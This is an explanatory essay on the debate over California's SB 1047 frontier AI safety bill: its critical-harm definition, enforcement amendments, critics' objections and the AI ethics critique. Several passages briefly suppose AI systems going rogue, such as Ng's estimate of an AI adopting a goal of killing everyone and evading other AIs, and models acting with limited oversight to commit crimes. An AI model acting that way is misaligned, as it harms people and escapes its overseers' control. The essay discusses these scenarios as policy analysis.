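# Catastrophic Harms and Present Harms in the Debate over California's SB 1047

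## What harms did SB 1047 cover?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The bill would have required companies that train them to take precautions against disasters, such as a biological weapons attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

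A leading objection to the bill was that it addressed hypothetical harms and passed over harms AI was already causing. Judging this objection requires care with terms, because people in the debate used "AI risk" to mean very different things. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), its June analysis of the bill, begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. In one sentence, the employees list risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" through manipulation and misinformation to human extinction.

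Three terms help to keep these apart:

- **Present harms** are harms from AI that people had already documented in 2024, such as discrimination by automated decisions, non-consensual deepfakes and misinformation. A faked recording of a candidate that reaches voters just before an election is one.
- **Catastrophic harm** means mass deaths or very large damage, far short of human extinction. An example would be an epidemic that kills ten thousand people after terrorists use an AI model to help them make the virus.
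- **Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The scenario in the employees' letter, in which people lose control of autonomous AI systems and die out as a result, belongs here.

"Present" describes the evidence for a harm, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe its size, so an AI disaster that had already happened would be both present and catastrophic. In 2024 the two categories hardly overlapped. The committee wrote that the bill addressed models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

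### From outline to veto

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which lawmakers use to collect reactions and which cannot advance at that stage of the year. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, described a plan that already contained most of SB 1047: safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability for foreseeable risks, and identity checks on the largest customers of cloud computing companies. Wiener argued that society had let social media spread before putting guardrails in place, and that repeating that mistake with AI "would be far more costly".

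Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. After objections and suggestions from industry, Wiener agreed to substantial changes, which were added on August 19 and 22. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9 the next day. These dates and counts come from the legislature's action history, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) confirms the Assembly count.

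Wiener's press releases gave different counts, 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Members sometimes change a vote after the roll call (the Journal records one such change that day, on another bill), which may explain the difference.

In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them.

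### Which models, and what their developers had to do

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, and to versions of those models further trained with more than $10 million worth of computing. It required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and they could not release it if the risk of one was unreasonable.

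Nearly all the bill's other provisions, from yearly outside audits to a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, also depended on the term "critical harm", so its definition largely determined what the bill covered.

### The definition of critical harm

The final wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to the governor. A harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modification of one, had caused it or "materially enabled" it. There were four categories:

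- **Weapons.** Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties result.
- **Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.** The attack leads to mass casualties or to at least $500 million of damage, and the model either carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.
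- **Crimes by a loosely supervised model.** A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
- **Other grave harms.** These had to be harms to "public safety and security", and as severe as those in the first three categories.

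The $500 million figure was an alternative to mass casualties only in the second and third categories. A chemical attack that closed a port for months but killed nobody would not have met the weapons definition, however much it cost. The attorney general would have had to argue that it belonged under "other grave harms". The bill's definitions also did not specify how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties", which left that decision to the courts.

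The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as when a model only repeated what was in a public chemistry textbook. This is a test of marginal risk, the risk that an AI model adds to what people could already do without it. The second was harm caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model had contributed nothing material to the software's ability to cause that harm. The third was harm that had no connection to the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

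The definition changed after the June version that the Assembly committee analyzed. The final text narrowed the infrastructure category by adding language about precise instructions. It also broadened the third category, which had been limited to conduct amounting to a "serious or violent felony", to cover a wider range of crimes.

Critical harm was a legal version of catastrophic harm, one of the three terms above. A bad industrial accident or a large wildfire can cause $500 million in damage, which is far short of human extinction. Supporters blurred the distinction between the two. The committee praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "human extinction", a phrase it took from the employees' letter. An extinction event would have met the definition, but so would far smaller disasters, and a developer's duties did not depend on believing that extinction was possible.

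The bill's definition also did not cover present harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, contrasted the bill with other states' efforts against misinformation, abuse and discrimination. It cited Colorado, which had legislated against algorithmic discrimination, and Utah, which required generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic.

### What the August amendments did to enforcement

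An anticipatory rule imposes a legal duty before the harm it targets has occurred. The June and final versions of SB 1047 were both anticipatory because they required developers to write safety protocols before training a model. The August amendments changed what the state could do, before any harm occurred, to a developer that ignored those duties.

Under the June version, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The committee's summary limited some other remedies, such as damages and shutdown orders, to cases of harm or imminent threat, but it listed the civil penalty without that limit. A company that skipped its safety protocol could thus have faced the penalty even if its model had caused no harm.

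The final text allowed the attorney general to fine a developer for breaching its safety duties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It also reduced the base of the fine to the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

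Press accounts overstated the change. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* reported that companies would now be liable only if their technology caused real harm or imminent danger. The final text did set that condition for fining developers over unsafe practices, but it listed injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) separately, without requiring harm. The attorney general could therefore still have asked a judge to make a developer write a missing protocol or hold back a release. On court orders, the final version was, if anything, less restrictive than the June version. Fines for retaliating against whistleblowers, and fines on auditors and computing companies that broke the rules that applied to them, did not require harm either.

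Two more changes made the bill milder. In June, the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final version required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Wiener also dropped a proposed state office for frontier models and the penalty for perjury.

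The bill that reached Newsom therefore still required developers to take precautions before any harm occurred, but its deterrent was weaker. A developer that skimped on precautions because it thought disaster unlikely risked little more than a court order until someone was hurt or about to be.

### Three cases

SB 1047 would not have covered an employer's use of an AI system that marks women down when ranking job applicants. Such discrimination doesn't kill anyone. Lost wages across the economy could conceivably add up to $500 million, but the third category also required conduct that would be a crime under the Penal Code, and hiring discrimination ordinarily falls under civil rights law. The fourth category concerned public safety and security. Even if the system ran on a covered model, the bill required developers to test for critical harms, not bias. A separate proposal, AB 2930, addressed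 discriminatory automated decisions, though the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reported that legislators had narrowed it to employment by August.

If a man uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a former partner and posts it online, the injury to her may be severe and lasting, but it affects one person and falls far outside SB 1047's categories of critical harm. The word "deepfakes" appears in the summary that precedes the bill's text, as part of a description of existing state law. Victims had to rely on other legislation, and the law firm Pillsbury listed deepfake nudes among the subjects of AI bills that Newsom had already signed while SB 1047 awaited his decision. SB 1047 expressly left all other legal duties and remedies in force, including those under such laws.

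ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* gave the loss of the state's electric grid as an example of what the bill's testing was meant to prevent. If hackers got a covered model to write step-by-step instructions for disabling substations, and the blackout did $2 billion of damage, that would be a critical harm unless the instructions were already within an ordinary person's reach. If the developer had released the model without assessing whether it could enable such harm, the attorney general could have sought damages and a fine.

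If the hackers had used the model only to polish the emails that tricked a grid operator into revealing a password, a court would have had to decide whether that amounted to "precise instructions" for the attack. If the blackout had cost $60 million and caused few injuries, it would have fallen below the threshold for critical harm. The developer might still have been fined if its breach of the bill's duties had caused the harm, because the penalty clause required only some bodily harm or property damage. If the hackers had done the full $2 billion of damage with a specialized model that cost $20 million to train from scratch, its developer would have had none of the bill's safety duties. Newsom gave this gap as one of his reasons for the veto.

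## What did critics mean by "hypothetical" harms?

Opponents of SB 1047 called the disasters it addressed "hypothetical", "theoretical" or "speculative". They used these words to make four different claims, often in the same paragraph:

- The evidence claim: there was little evidence that AI models would cause catastrophic harm.
- The priority claim: lawmakers should deal first with documented harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination.
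- The use claim: the law should govern how people use and deploy AI, not how companies develop models.
- The cost claim: the bill was certain to damage California's economy, while its benefits were conjectural.

Any one of these four claims could be true while the other three are false. Suppose nobody has good evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, but testing models for dangerous abilities costs little, no other safeguard would work as well, and the legislature has enough time to address deepfakes too. Then only the claim about evidence would be true, and the bill might still be worth passing as a precaution.

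Now suppose the evidence is strong, because a careful experiment has shown that a chatbot can help novices make a dangerous virus. Each of the other claims could still hold on its own:

- If testing models is cheap and effective, but lawmakers can pass only one AI bill this year and deepfakes are hurting thousands of people a week, the priority claim may be true.
- If lawmakers have time for both bills and testing is cheap and stops some attacks, but making DNA suppliers screen their customers would stop far more, the use claim is true.
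- If lawmakers have time for both and the model is the best place to intervene, but nobody knows which safeguards work and the required audits drive developers out of the state, the cost claim is true.

### Who made which claim

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, gave the objection its best-known form in a letter to Wiener on August 7, 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, she, Anna Eshoo, and six other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) gives their main arguments. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) asked the speaker of the Assembly to stop the bill even with Wiener's amendments.

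Outside Congress, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, joined seven other trade and policy groups in asking for a veto. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had founded the research team Google Brain, campaigned against the bill in his newsletter. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared AI models to electric motors. He had made a broader case about AI policy in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in the veto message of September 29.

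| Critic | Evidence | Priority | Use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren, August 7 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Eight House members, August 15 (Roll Call) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetChoice and seven other groups, August | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ng, in several texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newsom, September 29 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

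Two other prominent statements offered less argument. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, said that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". In her statement, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, she pointed to Lofgren's concerns and the letter from the eight members. She also made a version of the cost claim, calling the bill "more harmful than helpful" to her goal of having California lead in AI while protecting consumers, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

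Researchers and students at seven University of California campuses, Stanford, and the University of Southern California signed a statement saying the bill would harm the economy "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, quoted the statement in its campaign against the bill. The signers also objected to the "unscientific nature" of forecasting AI risks.

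### The evidence claim

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or weapons, and cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models. By contrast, she found "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She also cited a report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict access to them for now.

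NetChoice and the trade and policy groups that co-signed with it went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical", partly because nobody had ever used a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties. This was true, and the bill's supporters didn't dispute it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had judged it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, then among the strongest models, could cause a critical harm. But the bill covered models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, and the safety record of weaker models is little evidence of how safe those would be.

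The groups also cited a study that concluded that large language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were right, it would apply only to AI systems that turn against people on their own. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon doesn't need the model to learn anything by itself.

Ng proposed a more systematic test for such fears: list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. As an illustration, he estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 100 years:

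1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 0.1 percent).
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 percent).
3. The rogue system gains the means to do it (less than 1 percent).

The product is one in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. The 1 percent figure for the second step seems especially doubtful. If a common flaw in training caused the first system to go wrong, the others might well share it, and the chance that they would fail to stop the first system could be far higher.

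More importantly for SB 1047, the estimate concerns extinction, and hackers could use a model to black out a city without any of the three steps. Ng gave reasons but no numbers for his views on dangers closer to those in the bill. He expected AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, with exceptions such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank. He compared a chatbot's advice on biological weapons to advice on winning an Olympic medal, which may be sensible but leaves the work very hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also expected some warning, because drug companies would probably produce many cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist group could make a dangerous organism. He wanted Congress to fund federal agencies to estimate the odds properly.

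Wiener answered Lofgren on August 11. He called the risks "well-documented" and said that the developers of the most advanced models acknowledged them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had listed it as an area of concern. Wiener also cited Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, on the danger of leaving such a powerful technology entirely in private hands, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

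Lofgren and Wiener were partly arguing about different kinds of evidence. Lofgren asked for evidence of harm, and in August 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty attack carried out with a frontier model. Wiener cited expert judgments and developers' own warnings as evidence of danger, which was the only kind of evidence anyone could have had about models that didn't exist yet. Still, warnings are weaker evidence than test results. Developers know their models better than outsiders do, but Ng argued that large companies also gain from exaggerating the dangers, because fear leads to rules that keep out smaller competitors.

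### Was "existential" the right word?

Lofgren wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Wiener objected to this description. He said that the bill dealt with new pathogens and with cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and that "Terminator" scenarios were not its focus. He described the harms it covered as "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)".

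On this point Wiener was right. When Lofgren wrote, the definition of critical harm already covered disasters far short of extinction.

But Lofgren didn't invent the association. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written of the "existential risks" that many people saw in unchecked AI development, and had reprinted a one-sentence statement from 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had organized that statement, and its political arm was one of SB 1047's three sponsors. The word "existential" fairly described the worries of some of the bill's backers, but not the bill's requirements.

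The later letters from Congress were worded more like the bill itself. On August 15, the eight members wrote of "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo complained of "speculative misuse" and discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the bill covered.

The correction does not refute Lofgren's whole argument, because her August 7 letter also questioned the evidence for mass casualties. But the word made the bill look more speculative than it was. A person can reasonably think, as Ng did, that AI is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, and still worry that someone will use it to attack a power grid.

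### The priority claim

Lofgren listed the neglected harms as "misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts, and workforce displacement". The eight members gave a shorter list, and Lofgren and Eshoo added scams. Business groups quickly adopted the argument. Two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a Los Angeles business association, praised her and complained that the bill emphasized hypothetical risks while neglecting issues such as misinformation.

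This was an accurate description of SB 1047, but it is a reason to oppose the bill only if the bill took the place of something better. Similarly, an earthquake safety bill's failure to address house fires is a reason to vote against it only if the bill uses up money or time that fire safety needed. Ng made this kind of argument in his Senate testimony, writing that Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI and that worry about catastrophe might distract them from risky products already in use.

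Wiener told Lofgren that the premise did not hold in California, where the legislature usually considers each proposal by itself, while Congress often bundles related proposals into one large bill. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him making the same point in July: "You can't do everything in one bill."

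Some of the bill's opponents also weakened the priority claim. NetChoice and its co-signers argued that lawmakers should punish people who misuse AI, and noted that the legislature had already advanced several bills to do so. Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks posed by AI". Neither argued that SB 1047 had displaced those measures.

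Critics also disagreed about which harms were current. Newsom's list of "current, rapidly evolving risks" included misinformation, deepfakes and job disruption, much like Lofgren's, but it also included "threats to critical infrastructure". Attacks on critical infrastructure were one of the four categories of critical harm in SB 1047, so Newsom counted part of what the bill addressed as a current risk.

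### The use claim

Ng gave the fullest argument for regulating uses. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he distinguished a technology, which has many uses, from an application built for a particular purpose. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell from the motor whether the finished product will be safe. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or build only motors too weak to be useful. He thought regulators should inspect blenders and ban bombs instead.

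Ng also applied the motor comparison to laws that, like SB 1047, select models by the amount of computing used to train them. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run the machinery in a bioweapons lab. He preferred stricter rules for products with many users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than one with 100.

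The comparison works well for most present harms. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and a regulator can inspect the employer, which is a known business. The comparison works less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone planning a biological attack will not register a high-risk application with the state, and punishing the attacker afterwards comes too late to prevent the deaths. A motor also adds only motion to a bomb, whereas the worry about AI models is that they might provide the know-how.

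Ng argued that developers could not comply with the bill because nobody knew how to build a model that others couldn't adapt to harmful uses, or had a reliable way to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards. But these facts also weaken his case. If no one can control a model once it is public, the last chance to prevent its misuse is before its release. That favors some check before release, at least for models that might be very dangerous.

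Lofgren and Eshoo said California's law would not stop a developer in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could then download. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs materials and equipment, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Such rules would work even against attackers who use a foreign model or no model at all, but they would offer little protection against cyberattacks, which need few physical supplies.

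The proposal also shows how different the use claim and the evidence claim are. Strict controls on weapon-making tools make sense only if the threat of such weapons is serious. The two representatives instead disputed whether AI models added enough to that threat to justify regulating their developers, and whether a state law would help.

### The cost claim

Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California, and that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them. She noted that Meta had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there. NetChoice and its co-signers argued that the harms were theoretical but the damage to the economy was "all too real". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose commentary CalChamber quoted, feared that universities would lose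 access to the models they used for teaching and research.

Opponents' warnings about the harm the bill would do were also forecasts, and some depended on misreadings of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists four common misunderstandings. Opponents said that developers would have to prove that their models could never cause a disaster, that honest mistakes could send them to jail, that open models would need a "kill switch", and that the bill directly regulated startups and academics.

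Lofgren made a version of the kill-switch argument in her letter, writing that no entrepreneur would dare build on an AI system because the bill would let its developer turn it off at any time. Wiener replied that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models in their own possession. According to Brookings, earlier versions of the bill had clearly limited the duty in this way, a June amendment made the wording ambiguous, and the final amendments made the limit clear again.

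Wiener also disputed that companies would leave California. Critics had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law, he wrote, and it had not come true. Moving would not have helped a company much, because SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in the state.

The bill would have placed some real burdens on developers, who would have had to pay for an outside audit every year and keep written safety protocols. Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, warned that a jury might decide years later, when views on AI had changed, that precautions which had seemed reasonable at the time were not. However, Brookings noted that ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care. To the extent that the bill repeated existing law, it would have burdened developers less but also added less protection.

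Lofgren's best argument about the bill's benefits was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", with no standardized tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. Even someone convinced that AI will soon help terrorists could accept this and conclude that the required tests might miss the problem. Wiener answered that NIST had just published detailed draft guidance, that the bill's standards could develop along with the science, and that a legislature that waited for perfectly clear standards would never act. The bill's costs and benefits were therefore both uncertain, and the critics were wrong to treat only the benefits as uncertain.

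The cost claim also best suited opponents who did not object to the bill's aims. In its veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that regulation to promote AI safety was "critical". It criticized the bill's "unrealistic guarantees" and liability rules but did not dispute that AI might be dangerous.

### Newsom's position

Newsom accepted only part of the objection. He rejected its strongest form, that there was "no problem here to solve". He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails".

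Newsom nevertheless wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and faulted SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The two positions are compatible only if evidence means something other than a record of past disasters. "Trajectory" suggests measuring what successive models can do and projecting the trend. Newsom mentioned two efforts of roughly this kind: the federal US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks, and his own administration's studies of AI threats to California's infrastructure. He did not explain what findings would have justified a law like SB 1047, so his standard gave legislators little help in deciding when to act.

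He also made the use claim, writing that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, and took no account of whether an AI system operated in a "high-risk" setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is in tension with another of his objections, that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The first objection implies that the bill regulated too many harmless uses, and the second that it left out dangerous models. A law could in principle fix both problems, but its rules would have to depend on what each model can do as well as where people use it. Senator Wiener, in a response to the veto published by his office, complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

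Other critics welcomed the parts of the message they agreed with. Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and said the federal government should set them (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Ng praised Newsom's call for evidence and contrasted science with "science-fiction" (*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, 2024). Neither mentioned that Newsom had also called for action before a catastrophe.

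### Do the critics' interests matter?

Many of the bill's opponents stood to lose money if it passed, and some supporters treated this as a rebuttal of their arguments. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Opponents also questioned supporters' motives. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporting organizations because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. Ng wrote that nonprofits had a financial incentive to invent "phantoms" and raise money to fight them.

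A person's interests are a good reason to distrust a claim that others can't check. If a company says a safety audit would cost it $50 million, readers have to take its word for much of that, so it matters that the company wants to avoid the audit. But anyone can check that the bill's definition of critical harm leaves out deepfakes, or look for cases in which someone used an AI model to kill large numbers of people, so it doesn't matter whether a lobbyist or a professor makes these points.

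Opponents' inconsistency is stronger evidence of insincerity than their interest in defeating the bill. Wiener pointed out that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that industry figures who had raised safety concerns were now dismissing them as science fiction. These inconsistencies are good reason to doubt that these opponents cared much about victims of deepfakes, or believed everything they said about risk. They don't show which of the opponents' statements was false, or whether the state should have dealt with deepfakes first.

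The argument about motives also does not apply to critics who had no AI company to protect. Researchers who studied bias and accountability in AI made the priority claim too, and Lofgren and Eshoo cited the congressional testimony of one of them, the linguist Emily Bender.

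## What did AI ethics researchers and civil society groups say?

Bender belongs to a loose group of researchers who study bias, working conditions and accountability in AI. Many of them argue that talk of AI catastrophe benefits the companies that develop AI and neglects the people AI has already harmed. This argument, the AI ethics critique, resembles the priority claim that members of Congress and business groups made against SB 1047. But the researchers made their argument before the bill existed, and unlike the business groups, they want stricter regulation of AI companies.

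### The founding texts

In 2021, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together based on probability, without understanding them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, cited that paper in an open letter. The signers, who included Elon Musk, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a passage from the letter in its analysis of SB 1047. In that passage, the signers mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace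 us".

The four researchers replied on March 31 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. Its summary describes AI's harms as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The researchers wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

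The researchers agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They also objected to the institute's longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future and that they associated with hopes of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people.

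Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this last objection in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper published in April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task, and that their ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of extinction belong to the same tradition, and both use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

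Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but that nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Lofgren used the lack of reliable tests as an argument against SB 1047, while Gebru and Torres use it as an argument against trying to build AGI at all.

Bender has continued the critique with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR. They wrote the book *The AI Con* and host a podcast on which they ridicule exaggerated claims about AI. In May 2026, they and their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, went through a video of a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted on AI's existential threat (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). All three were dismayed that a politician with a long record on labor rights had adopted the language of extinction.

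### How the argument works

The critique combines four claims, each of which supports the next:

1. People who warn of catastrophe credit AI with powers it lacks.
2. By treating AI as an agent with a will of its own, they draw attention away from the companies that build and sell it, and let those companies define the problem.
3. People whom AI is already harming then get less attention.
4. The warnings continue to spread because a narrow circle of wealthy funders pays for them.

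David Krueger, an AI researcher on Sanders's panel, said that the danger of losing control of AI came from autonomous agents rather than chatbots. Bender replied that an agent was just a "synthetic text extruding machine" connected to other software, and therefore took random actions in the world. Maréchal said there was an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the warnings.

This is the weakest part of the critique. By 2026, programmers were relying on AI agents to write large amounts of working software, which would have been impossible if the agents' actions were random. There is also no consensus among scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hanna acknowledged that researchers like them had scientific standing but thought they had lost their way.

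Whether AI understands anything also matters less for SB 1047 than for the Sanders panel, because a model that can write code that shuts down a power station is dangerous even if it understands nothing.

Maréchal said everyone agrees that humans decide how many nuclear weapons to build and when to use them, whereas the panelists talked as if an imaginary future being had all the agency. Hanna complained that Krueger's focus on autonomy absolved the many officials and companies that connect AI to critical systems.

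This is a fair criticism of how people talk about AI, because a senator who asks what a superintelligence will want may overlook the company selling it. But it doesn't apply to SB 1047, which held developers responsible even when a model had acted with little human oversight. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, also shared the critics' concern about concentrated power. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024), it complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models.

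The charge that talk of catastrophe lets developers define the problem had some basis in 2023. That year Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, urged Congress to regulate AI, and many people suspected him of wanting rules that suited his company, according to Goldman. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the statement on extinction.

The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote letters opposing the binding rules California proposed that year. Only Anthropic differed, writing after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Warnings of catastrophe may help developers as long as they lead only to hearings and voluntary promises, but here they led to a bill that most of the large developers tried to stop.

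**Victims.** "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' 2023 article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Three years later, Hanna made the same complaint about Sanders, who had mentioned data centers and labor only in passing.

Present harms are real, but the claim that warnings of catastrophe cause people to neglect them needs separate evidence, and the critics have mostly offered examples. One example is even evidence against it. To rebut Sanders's statement that the Senate had ignored existential risk, Bender noted that one of the nine AI Insight Forums, a series of Senate meetings, had been entirely about it, which left eight for other subjects.

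**Funders.** Mitchell told Reuters that the 2023 letter promoted priorities and a view of AI that suited the backers of the Future of Life Institute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about $4.2 million. By 2026, Maréchal was worried about money from effective altruists more broadly. She said they were paying for fellowships and think tanks in Washington and spending heavily on congressional primaries, which gave progressives a motive to ally with them.

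As with the bill's opponents, a financial motive does not show that a claim is false, and neither does an idea's history. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that donors have too much influence over which questions researchers study and which bills politicians hear about.

### What critics said about SB 1047 itself

Someone who accepts the whole critique could still favor or oppose SB 1047, because the bill addressed harms the critics considered speculative but also made large AI companies legally accountable, which the critics wanted. The researchers and advocates who commented on the bill were divided largely along these lines, and few rejected it outright.

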